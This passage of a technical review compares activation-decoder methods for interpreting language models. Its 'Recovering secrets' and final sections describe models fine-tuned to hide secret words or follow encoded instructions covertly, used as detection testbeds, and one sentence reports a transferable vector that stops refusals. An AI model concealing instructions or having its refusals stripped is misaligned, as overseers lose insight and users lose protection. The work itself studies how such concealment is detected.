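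The MLP results count somewhat against the conclusion. All the MLPs had a rank-64 LoRA, yet their losses were about the same as those of the attention adapters with rank 16. If the decoder's capacity were decisive, the MLPs should have done better. However, most of the bottleneck runs trained the LoRA at a tenth of the default learning rate, which may have kept the extra rank from helping. The researchers acknowledge these differences in an appendix and give more weight to comparisons within a matched group than to comparisons between MLPs and attention.

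The best attention adapter has only a small advantage over the best MLP. Its loss of 1.639 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 19.4 percent per token, compared with 18.8 percent for the MLP. Token overlap doesn't show which is better, because the paper reports two scores for each adapter and they give opposite rankings. The MLP scores higher in one table (0.296 against 0.284), and the attention adapter scores higher in another (0.321 against 0.308).

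Changing the decoder had a larger effect. With the same Llama activations, the held-out loss was 1.917 for a Qwen3 decoder with 0.6 billion parameters, 1.639 with 4 billion, 1.626 with 8 billion and 1.505 with 14 billion. But the 8-billion-parameter decoder gave worse answers than the 4-billion one, with a BERTScore of 0.315 compared with 0.369. A larger decoder may also improve because it has learned more about which facts tend to go together, so it can predict a likely country or profession with less information from the activation.

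### What remains without the activation

The UAV researchers tested six versions of the system to separate the adapter's contribution from the LoRA's. They plotted the scores but didn't list the values, so the table gives their description of the results.

| Version | Soft tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | None | Poor, especially on facts |
| Original decoder, random adapter | From an untrained adapter | No better |
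| Original decoder, first-stage adapter | From an adapter trained only to reconstruct text | Modest improvement |
| Mismatched training | From an adapter trained on activations paired with the wrong targets | Plotted but not discussed |
| LoRA without activations | None | Much better on classification-style questions, weak on facts and summaries |
| Full system | From the fully trained adapter | Best on facts and summaries |

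Injecting arbitrary vectors with the random adapter doesn't help. The LoRA without activations improves answers about tone, emotion and topic even though it receives only the question, so those improvements come from the output prior. The reference answers often follow set patterns, such as naming a tone and then quoting phrases that convey it, so an answer can overlap with the reference by copying the pattern.

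UAV also scores about the same as its competitors on classification-style questions. On Qwen3-4B activations, it scored 0.272 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Activation Oracles and LatentQA, which fine-tune the decoder without a separate adapter, scored 0.270 and 0.264. On fact questions, UAV scored 0.233, Activation Oracles 0.129 and LatentQA 0.200. The fact questions are therefore a much better test of whether a decoder is reading the activation.

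The gap between the full system and the LoRA alone probably overstates how much the activation contributes. The LoRA was trained with 64 soft tokens in front of the question, so removing them gives the decoder a kind of input it never saw in training. A fairer baseline would be a LoRA trained only on the questions and answers, which would learn to guess as well as possible from the question alone. The mismatched training run is close to this baseline if each question kept its own answer and only the activation was wrong, but the paper doesn't specify which parts were swapped.

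### Right topic, wrong details

Overlap scores are a poor guide to whether an answer is true, so in the UAV study two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, compared answers with the original text. Each judge rated 50 answers of each type from 0 to 5, once for topic and once for detail. The table shows the share of answers that scored 3 or more, which means the text at least partly supports them. Where a cell gives a range, its ends are the two judges' results.

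| Type of question | Topic | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 64–70% | 24–30% |
| Comprehension | 40–54% | 24–26% |
| Summaries | 8–16% | 4–6% |

Only about a quarter of the factual answers were even partly right in their details. With 50 answers per type, the standard errors are about 6 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between topic and detail accuracy.

The errors show that when the decoder lacks a detail, it substitutes a wrong one of the same type. The system answered "Republican" instead of "Democratic" when asked for the political affiliation of a candidate in the 1960 South Carolina Senate election. It placed a district of Osaka in Kita-ku instead of Nishinari-ku, and called a plant "the starflower" when the text had "Robin's plantain". A reader without the source text would have no reason to doubt any of these answers.

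Shared words can also make a wrong answer look better than it is. One text reported that Syria had redeployed some of its security forces in Lebanon. The system described Lebanese security forces moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinians. This description also mentions Lebanon and security forces, but it changes who did what. Summaries got the lowest scores from the judges, although UAV's BERTScore on Qwen3-4B was higher for summaries (0.323) than for classification (0.315).

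### Reusing the decoder for another target model

If the LoRA mostly learns how to answer questions, it should still work when the activations come from a different model. The UAV paper tests this with adapter-only transfer, which means training the full system on one target model, freezing the decoder and its LoRA, and then training a new adapter from scratch for a second target model.

For Qwen3-4B activations, a LoRA trained on Llama activations gave an overall BERTScore of 0.347, compared with 0.344 for a system trained entirely on Qwen activations. For Llama activations, using a LoRA trained on Qwen activations reduced token overlap from 0.284 to 0.268. The first comparison is limited evidence that the LoRA transfers well, because the original Qwen system used an older recipe with a rank-16 LoRA, as the researchers note. The transferred LoRA had rank 64, which may have offset some of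 the loss from transfer.

Still, a LoRA that had memorised which Llama activation goes with which answer would not help with Qwen activations, unless the new adapter learned to imitate Llama's soft tokens. The simpler explanation is that the LoRA learned the task, including the format and likely answers, and how to use soft tokens of this kind. The experiment doesn't show what the new adapter learned. The adapter has about 241 million parameters and was trained on the same questions and answers, so it could have memorised answers itself.

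### Rep2Text: the same idea without questions

Several of the same researchers had already studied the first of UAV's two tasks on its own. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained adapters to reconstruct 16-token Wikipedia passages from the activation at the last token. The adapter is a two-layer MLP with a linear path around it:

xᵢ = LN(Wₛh + gᵢmᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the MLP's output for soft token i, and gᵢ is a trained number that controls how much of it to add. When the target model and the decoder have the same width, Wₛ is the identity matrix, so the linear path passes h on unchanged.

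With a frozen decoder, Zhao and colleagues recovered roughly half of the tokens. Their ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-token overlap, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. The errors resemble UAV's. For example, the reconstruction of a page listing people called Rob James kept the page's structure but listed people called Mark Jones, including a singer.

The width of the MLP hardly mattered. When Zhao and colleagues increased the hidden layer from half the width of the activation to eight times its width, overlap of single tokens rose slightly and scores for meaning barely changed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama decoder, this increases the MLP's size from about 143 million to 2.3 billion parameters. The number of soft tokens had a larger effect. Results improved from one soft token up to 16, the length of the passage, and got worse at 32.

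Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 640,000 passages also raised the BERTScore from 0.636 to 0.798, though the last doubling added only 0.016. Pepper and colleagues had tens of thousands of SAE labels, so a comparably large adapter would have had far less training data.

Training the decoder as well helped only slightly in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Continuing to train the adapter together with a LoRA raised ROUGE-1 by 0.03, and the 960,000 training passages added in this phase may explain part of the gain. They conclude that the adapter accounts for most of the performance. UAV reached the opposite conclusion about the decoder, but on a different task. A frozen language model can already write a Wikipedia sentence, whereas UAV's decoder had to learn a particular style of question answering. Larger decoders did not do better in *Rep2Text*, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama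 decoder reconstructed Mistral-7B's inputs at least as well as Qwen decoders of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

*Rep2Text* also reports results for a control with mismatched pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained one adapter on correct pairs, a second on activations paired with unrelated passages, and a third on passages with their words in reverse order.

| Training pairs | Training loss | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
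|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.329 | 0.474 | 0.782 |
| Reversed words | – | 0.410 | 0.738 |
| Unrelated passages | 3.078 | 0.076 | 0.396 |

The scores in the last row show how well a language prior alone can do, as Zhao and colleagues intended. Scores on new passages can't reveal lookup here, so the training loss is a better measure of it. After four passes through the data, the loss was still more than twice as high on the wrong pairs as on the correct ones. If the pairing stayed fixed between passes, the MLP had memorised little. The reversed passages are good evidence of reading, because the decoder's language prior favours normal word order and the adapter had to counteract it.

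None of this separates reading the target's conclusions from text inversion, since text inversion is the task.

### No matched test of linear and MLP adapters

Neither UAV nor *Rep2Text* includes a linear adapter. Setting every gᵢ to zero in *Rep2Text* would switch off the MLP, but it would also make all 16 soft tokens identical, so the result wouldn't be a fair substitute for one. No published experiment appears to compare linear and MLP adapters in front of an activation decoder with everything else held equal. The closest evidence comes from related problems, and it is mixed.

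Two studies predict one model's activations from another's. *NinaXander* (2026) used RWKV, a recurrent network, and Pythia, a transformer. The nonlinear adapter explained 55.8 percent of the variance when predicting in one direction and 57.6 percent in the other. The best affine map explained 48.7 and 53.5 percent, which is 87 and 93 percent of what the nonlinear adapter explained.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. Two of the methods it compares match the models' layers by relative depth. One fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, while the other trains a single projection for all layers, followed by a small nonlinear network. Between models of similar size, the linear method ranked the correct match first 54.1 percent of the time, and the nonlinear method did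 so 72.7 percent of the time.

That difference may have more to do with overfitting than with nonlinearity. Sudakov and colleagues trained on at most 1,030 conversations and used one activation per layer from each prompt. Each layer's separate regression therefore had fewer examples than Llama-3.1-8B's activations have dimensions, which makes overfitting more likely. The shared projection could learn from all layers.

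*MERLIN* (2025) comes closer to decoding, because its adapter connects a multilingual encoder to a language model that writes answers. The paper tests this setup on maths problems in ten languages. On one benchmark, a linear adapter with 3.68 million parameters averaged 77.1 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for a three-layer MLP with 13.64 million. On a second, the linear adapter scored 79.6 percent and a two-layer MLP 79.2 percent. The additional layers didn't help here, but the adapter also had less to unpack, because the encoder supplies a whole sequence of vectors rather than a single activation.

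UAV's preference for attention doesn't hold in every setting either. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) compresses long texts into a sequence of vectors for a decoder to read. In its experiments, a two-layer MLP reached a lower training loss than an adapter with an attention layer before the MLP, and it needed less computation.

A simple, direct test of the GELU's effect would be to remove it from UAV's no-bottleneck MLP. This leaves y = W₃W₁ LN(h) plus a constant, which is an affine function of the normalised activation. The hidden layer has 5,120 units, more than the 4,096 numbers in the activation, so W₃W₁ can still represent any linear map to the 64 soft tokens. The parameter count, the LoRA and the data would stay the same. An experimenter would tune the learning rate separately for each version, then compare the two versions' answers to fact questions about new texts.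 Training both again on mismatched pairs would show whether the GELU also makes lookup easier.

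## Adapters trained to match two models' activations, without seeing any descriptions

The trained adapters described so far all learned from descriptions, answers or the target model's input text, so they may have partly learned how to write good answers. An adapter can instead learn only to convert one model's activations into those of another model run on the same text. A decoder that can already read the second model's activations can then read the first's through the adapter. This training uses no descriptions, so the adapter can't learn the output prior or memorise which label goes with which vector. *SAEVerbalizer* uses such an adapter to describe SAE features of two small Gemma 3 models with a decoder made from a larger one.

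### Training the decoder first

The decoder is Gemma 3 27B. Its prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the method adds the feature's direction v to the activations of the last four prompt tokens at the output of layer 16:

h′ = h + 0.2 n̄ v/‖v‖

Here n̄ is the average length of the activations at those four positions, so every feature enters at a fifth of their strength.

Training freezes all layers up to and including layer 16 and updates the later layers, which make up about three quarters of the model. The frozen layers never process the injected direction, and freezing them keeps the model's layer-16 activations unchanged. The SAE's directions have meaning only in relation to those activations, and the adapter learns to imitate those same activations. The later layers learn to describe features, but they could still memorise labels or learn an output prior.

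The labels come from the public website Neuronpedia. The researchers hand-checked 200 features from another layer of the 27B model. For 155, the passages that activated the feature had no coherent pattern, and only 23 of the remaining 45 labels were accurate. The researchers therefore used a Qwen model to filter the training labels. Pepper and colleagues used different SAEs, but an error rate this high makes noisy labels a more credible cause of the overfitting they found.

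A Qwen model also judged whether each description agreed with the feature's label, accepting broader, narrower and closely associated concepts. After training on 48,000 features, the decoder's descriptions of unseen features agreed with

- 52.3 percent of 1,000 labels that met the training standard
- 80.5 percent of 200 labels that met a stricter standard, for features early in the dictionary, which this type of SAE prioritises
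- 56.1 percent of 1,000 labels that met the stricter standard, sampled from the whole dictionary.

Before training, the model scored between 1 and 3 percent on each set. Training on 1,500 features raised the scores to 36.4, 74.0 and 41.3 percent. Those features are far too few to cover the dictionary's concepts, so much of the training probably taught the model to express what it could already partly interpret.

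Stock answers and a lenient judge don't explain these scores, since a decoder trained the same way on late-layer features of the 1B model wrote descriptions that matched only 4 to 7 percent of the labels. It is harder to rule out that the decoder looks up labels it learned in training, because an unseen feature may closely resemble a training feature. But when the researchers injected a feature for river names together with one for overflowing, the decoder wrote "river overflow", which is not simply a stored label for either. They selected this example, so it doesn't show how often such combinations work.

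### Fitting the map

For each token i of a text, let xᵢ be the small model's activation and yᵢ the 27B model's activation at layer 16. The adapter minimises the average squared error over N tokens:

loss = (1/(N dₜ)) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²

where dₜ is the width of the 27B model's activations. The small models' activations come from layer 7 of the 1B model and layer 9 of the 4B model, which, like layer 16, are about a quarter of the way through. All three models share a tokenizer, so every token has an exact counterpart. W has about 6 million entries for the 1B model and 14 million for the 4B model. The final adapters had trained on about 25 and 33 million tokens of educational web text, respectively, far more than either could memorise.

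The adapter learns from whole activations, but its job is to translate a feature's direction, which is a change in an activation. The corresponding change in its output is

A(h + v) − A(h) = (W(h + v) + b) − (Wh + b) = Wv

The bias cancels, so this adapter can't send the decoder a constant instruction, as Pepper and colleagues' scalar affine adapter does.

Labels influence the adapter only through the choice of which version to keep. The researchers measured agreement on the 200 early features every 1,000 training steps and kept the best of five versions. That choice can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about the labels. It may slightly inflate the score on those 200 features, but the researchers didn't use the other two test sets to make it.

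### Reading the features of smaller models

The table compares the adapter with decoders trained directly on each small model's own features. All scores are percentages of labels.

| Features | Decoder | Training standard | Strict, early | Strict, whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 7 | 1B, trained on these features | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.7 |
| 1B, layer 7 | 27B through the adapter | 18.2 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
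| 4B, layer 9 | 4B, trained on these features | 37.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| 4B, layer 9 | 27B through the adapter | 32.8 | 49.0 | 32.1 |

For the 4B model, using the adapter gave 81 to 88 percent of the directly trained decoder's score. For the 1B model, it scored slightly higher than the directly trained decoder on all three sets, though differences this small could be noise. An affine map trained without descriptions can therefore preserve much of the information a decoder needs, at least between models of one family.

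The comparison doesn't isolate the loss caused by the map, because the 27B decoder is much larger than the other two and was trained on 48,000 features, while each of the others was trained on 24,000. These advantages may hide a larger loss. Training a decoder for the 27B model on descriptions of mapped 4B directions would show how much of the shortfall further training could recover.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain why a linear map might be enough. Suppose that two models each compress the same long vector u, which records the features of the text, so that h₁ = P₁u and h₂ = P₂u, leaving out constants. Then

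h₂ = P₂P₁⁺h₁

where P₁⁺, the pseudo-inverse of P₁, recovers as much of u as h₁ retains. The equation is exact only if the first model discards nothing that the second keeps. Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same tokenizer and training data. In their tests, a vector that made Gemma 2 2B stop refusing harmful requests had the same effect on the 9B model after an affine map.

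Even within a model family, the fit is imperfect. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) ran text through the early layers of a small model, mapped the activations into a larger model's space, and ran them through the larger model's later layers. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the combination had a next-token loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone and 2.36 for the large one. Mapping the activations into the larger model's space and back gave a loss of 2.53, so the map had preserved nearly all the information, but the larger model's later layers couldn't use all of it in that form. *SAEVerbalizer*'s decoder may have the same difficulty, since its later layers trained only on the 27B model's own features.

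The losses also varied by language and by type of feature. When Chen and colleagues mapped vectors that make a model answer in a particular language, the vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. SAE features related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, while those related to sentence structure transferred more consistently. An average agreement score can therefore be high even if the decoder regularly misdescribes a group of features.

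### From Llama to Ministral

Results are much worse when the two models come from different families. In one experiment, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* gave activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral's Ministral-8B. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency, and a response counted as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. The study tested a decoder fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, and untrained Patchscopes with an affine map between the two models.

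| Fact | Patchscopes, Llama decoder | Patchscopes, Ministral decoder and affine map | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Food's country | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Product's company | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

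The fall from 0.79 to 0.00 looks like strong evidence against linear maps, but the fine-tuned decoder didn't use one. The researchers trained Ministral directly on Llama's activations, with the settings they had used for Llama, so its weights had to learn both the translation and the task. (The fine-tuned Llama scores appear to be averages over 15 layers, but the currency score at layer 15 alone is almost the same, 0.78.)

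The affine map appears only in the Patchscopes columns, where average accuracy fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Patchscopes was already so inaccurate when Llama read its own activations that the map could not lower its accuracy by much. These results don't show whether a linear map between the two families would be good enough for a capable decoder.

Sample outputs suggest that the fine-tuned Ministral had learned something narrower than a general translation. On a question like those in its training data, it correctly described an assistant with a creative, artistic style. When asked which country's battalion had given up a Vietnamese town, it answered that a new species of butterfly came from Australia. The researchers say that inadequate training may be the cause and that cross-family decoding may still be possible. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a Qwen decoder read Llama activations about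 as well as Llama itself did, but its adapter had first learned to reconstruct text.

### An MLP compared with an untrained MLP

If linear maps fail between model families, a nonlinear map might work. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained MLPs to convert one model's middle-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of a text, into another model's. The study tested on 20 new questions whether each converted activation was closer to the second model's activation for the same question than to that model's activations for the other 19.

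| Models | Trained MLP | Untrained MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first three rows show that an adapter can learn some correspondence between models from different companies. FLAN-T5 differs more from the others because its encoder computes each token's activations using later tokens as well as earlier ones.

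The untrained MLP shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the matches, but it is a weak baseline. Its random weights weren't fitted to the second model's activations, so almost any successful training would beat it. It also can't show whether the nonlinearity helped. Testing that would require a linear map fitted to the same pairs, which the study doesn't include. With only 20 questions, the trained MLP's 45 percent has a confidence interval of 25 to 65 percent, so a linear map would have to do much better or worse to give a clear answer.

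A close match between activations also didn't guarantee that the second model could use them. Cárdenas Piepereit injected converted activations during generation and checked whether the resulting text resembled the original question more than the other questions. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none when the activation came from the wrong question. It never worked in the two pairs where Mistral received the activations. The 7 successes are weaker evidence than the reported p-value of 0.047 suggests, because the 30 trials were ten questions run three times each. Even the successes carried over little detail. An activation for a question about bicycle wheels led Phi-3 to write about how many legs animals have.

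### Tokenizers, families and training text

The successful within-family tests above all used models with the same tokenizer and similar training data, so they can't separate the effects of these two factors. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It fits affine maps between the final activations of 34 pairs of models and uses the second model's output layer to select the words. When two tokenizers split a text differently, the method pairs each token with the other model's first token that ends at or after the same character.

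The share of tokens that matched exactly between the two models had a correlation of 0.898 with the quality of the generated text. The models didn't have to be from the same family. Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly on its own and 68 through the output layer of Llama 3 8B. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave worse results regardless of how well the tokens matched.

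However, the maps worked only in the last one or two layers and failed almost completely in the early and middle layers, which activation decoders usually read. A model's final activations mainly serve to predict the next token, and two models with similar vocabularies have nearly the same predictions to represent. The correlation with tokenizers may therefore be weak evidence about features in the middle layers. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compares how models group tokens into concepts. It also found strong alignment between Qwen models of different sizes but weak alignment across families.

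*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports more favourable results for linear maps, covering 11 models from five families and all 110 ordered pairs among them. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54 percent of the effect of the second model's own vector for controlling refusals. The paper attributes much of the variation in such results to the text used to fit the map. That text doesn't determine how W treats directions along which the training activations don't vary, which may also be why the full-rank adapter trained on Llama topic vectors did badly on SAE features. This could also explain some of the failure between Llama and Ministral, where the map was fitted on conversations with an assistant and tested on factual text.

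In *SAEVerbalizer*, W starts at zero, so any part of a feature that the educational web text doesn't cover is still mapped to zero after training. The method then rescales the rest to full strength before injecting it. W could therefore remove most of a feature for chat formatting or an uncommon language, and the decoder would describe the remainder as fluently as it describes any other feature.

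## Fine-tuning the decoder to answer questions about activations

If the decoder starts as a copy of the target model, the target's activations already have the right width. Researchers can then leave out the adapter, inject the activations almost unchanged, and fine-tune the decoder with LoRA to interpret them. The decoder also learns to answer questions, so a user can ask about one aspect of an activation instead of getting a general description.

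### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this design in *LatentQA*. They ran a target model on synthetic conversations in which a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, gave the assistant a personality or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder received the target's activations from layer 15 in place of its own placeholder activations at layer 0, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?". The training set had 16,732 examples.

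A decoder could learn to answer such questions by recovering the words of the system prompt from the activations at those words. Pan and colleagues therefore hid those activations for part of the training, leaving only the activations from the user's message and sometimes the reply. This blocks the easiest shortcut, but when the reply's activations are included, the decoder can still infer the tone from the reply's words, such as pirate slang.

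Another problem with this data, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), is that many of the questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not retain. Training still rewards the decoder for giving the most likely answer in these cases, so it learns to guess.

The released decoder may also be hard to use. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its published code and checkpoint, although other groups have trained working decoders on the same data.

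### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA into a general-purpose reader. Their decoder, the oracle, receives a prompt that gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each target activation vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at the placeholder:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖

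The two terms have equal length, so the scale does not need tuning. The formula also discards the original length of vᵢ, so an activation difference between two nearly identical models is injected at full strength even if it is mostly noise.

Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing hᵢ, as in LatentQA. But at this layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding to hᵢ.

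The oracle's first two layers process only text, so hᵢ doesn't depend on the activations. For a given prompt, the formula is therefore a scalar affine adapter applied to the normalised activation, with b = hᵢ and α = ‖hᵢ‖. LoRA trains both values by changing the first two layers. Unlike Pepper and colleagues' smallest adapter, it can also change all the later layers.

The LoRA has rank 64 and covers every linear layer. Training used about a million examples:

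| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the activations, in web text and chats |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answers to the LatentQA questions |

Karvonen and colleagues wanted the oracle to treat activations as another kind of input, like images, and to give useful answers to questions very unlike those it was trained on. Earlier decoders each handled one narrow task. A general decoder would need no new training or tuning for each investigation. Context prediction can supply unlimited training data because it needs no labels. For Qwen3-8B, training took about ten hours on one GPU.

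### Recovering secrets

The main tests used target models fine-tuned to hide something. In the Taboo task, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT each learned to give hints about one secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so it couldn't have found the word by text inversion or lookup. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time. The best earlier method using a model's internals scored 4 percent, and always guessing the same one of the 20 words would score 5 percent.

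Another set of models, made from Llama-3.3-70B, received an encoded secret instruction and followed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that used model internals. This is weaker evidence of reading than the Taboo result, because the prompt contained the encoded secret.

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. On the open-weight models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. The target models answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly. The oracle may have missed most of the facts, or the activations for a name may not contain them. Linear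 probes reached only 25 percent on a related dataset, which suggests the facts are hard to extract by any method.

In a further test, the oracle read the difference between the activations of an original model and a copy fine-tuned on bad advice, such as risky financial tips. An investigating agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the fine-tuning but not that the advice was bad. An existing method scored about the same but, unlike the oracle, needed tuning for each model.

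### What varied training adds

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether variety in training helps by adding the training tasks one at a time. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two. Because adding tasks also adds examples, they compared two Qwen3-8B oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. The oracle trained with context prediction did better on most tests than the one trained without it. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

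Varied training data seems to help, but oracles can generalise without it. An oracle trained only on system prompts was within error of the best earlier internals-based methods on all three secret-keeping tasks. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle was 35 percent accurate on the fictional people, and the choice of training mixture made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues fully fine-tuned that oracle instead of using LoRA, but they also changed the injection, the prompts and the data, so its higher score isn't evidence that full fine-tuning works better.

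A replication supports the claim that oracles generalise to new questions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the same recipe. It was tested on three tasks absent from its training: identifying a text's language, its news category and whether a word was singular or plural. It scored between 84 and 92.5 percent, where guessing would score 50. The researchers conclude that it had learned to read activations in general, but all three tasks concern properties of the input text. The Taboo result is better evidence that an oracle can read more than such properties.

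Bauer and colleagues improved the method without enlarging the trained part of the decoder. They replaced the LatentQA data with questions about a target model's written reasoning. The oracle received activations from the earlier part of the reasoning and answered questions about the later part, written to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. The new data raised the score on their benchmark, where zero is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Using activations from five layers instead of one, training on text written by the target model, and injecting the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. They still describe the gains in capability as marginal. Further training on narrow tasks never beat linear probes.

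### Does a model explain itself best?

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles start from the same weights as their target models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether this helps. They fine-tuned several decoders to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, injecting each feature in place of a word embedding. If the decoder was a different kind of model, they first passed the feature through a linear projection.

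In the table, label agreement is a language model's rating of how well a description matches the feature's label. The other column scores descriptions of ordinary activations. A second model used each description to predict where in a text the activation's direction would be strong, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the real values. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

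| Decoder | Label agreement, new SAE features | Prediction score, ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
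| Untrained injection, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues call the matching model's advantage "privileged access". The matching model also needed less training data. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8 percent of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final label agreement, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 percent.

However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did as well as the target itself, so the advantage comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model's projection to match the two models' activations, without any descriptions, nearly tripled its score on ordinary activations, which also supports this explanation. The version with a random projection was also at a disadvantage because LoRA could make only low-rank updates to that projection.

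The last two rows show how much a decoder can achieve without learning to read activations. Copying the label of the most similar training feature gives 58.5 for label agreement, so only the 18 points above that are clear evidence that a decoder is doing more than lookup. On ordinary activations, training on SAE features raised the score by only 6 to 7 points over untrained injection, though the untrained method was given five attempts.

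Li and colleagues found a larger advantage when decoders predicted how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B 58.1 percent. This task doesn't require access to internals, because the decoder has the question and can work out an answer without the hint. A copy of Qwen3-8B will tend to give the same answer as Qwen3-8B.

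### A rank-4 LoRA compared with an adapter

Pepper and colleagues made the most direct comparison between fine-tuning the decoder and adding an adapter. They trained Activation Oracles with a rank-4 LoRA on the same data as their adapters. All scores below have standard errors of 0.6 points.

| Test | Rank-4 LoRA | Frozen decoder with adapter | Type of adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, right topic ranked first | 81.6% | 82.9% | Full-rank affine |
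| New Goodfire features, texts that activated the feature | 62.3% | 59.2% | Scalar affine |

Pepper and colleagues call the performance comparable. That is fair for topics, but the LoRA leads by 3.1 points on SAE features, which is more than noise would explain.

At rank 4, LoRA adds 4(d + k) parameters to each d × k matrix. This comes to about 10.5 million parameters if it covers every linear layer of Llama-3.1-8B, as in Karvonen and colleagues' recipe. The full-rank adapter has 16.8 million, so the two systems that tied on topics are similar in size. On SAE features, the LoRA had about 2,500 times as many parameters as the scalar affine adapter but scored only 3 points higher.

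So for vectors that mostly represent one concept, freezing the decoder reduces performance only slightly if the adapter suits the data. Lookup is as unlikely to explain the LoRA's scores as the adapters'. The comparison is weaker evidence about Activation Oracles as Karvonen and colleagues built them. Those have 16 times the rank and are supposed to get their main strength from training on varied questions, whereas the rank-4 versions learned only from Pepper and colleagues' labels and topic descriptions. Ordinary activations combine many features, so they would require more processing in the later layers. The LoRA might also have a larger advantage on them, or more opportunity to invent details.

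### Oracles that learn to ignore a concept

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle trained on one particular target model did not read that model best. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints about the word and others refused to discuss it. Half of each kind were also trained on ordinary conversations, which made 20 target models in all. They then trained a separate oracle on each target's activations, using Karvonen and colleagues' data.

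The effect was clearest for targets that gave hints and were fine-tuned without ordinary conversations. The looser score in the last column also counts close associates of the word as correct.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

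The differences were smaller for targets that refused, which all the oracles read less accurately. In another test, the target hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. The blind spot therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on the target.

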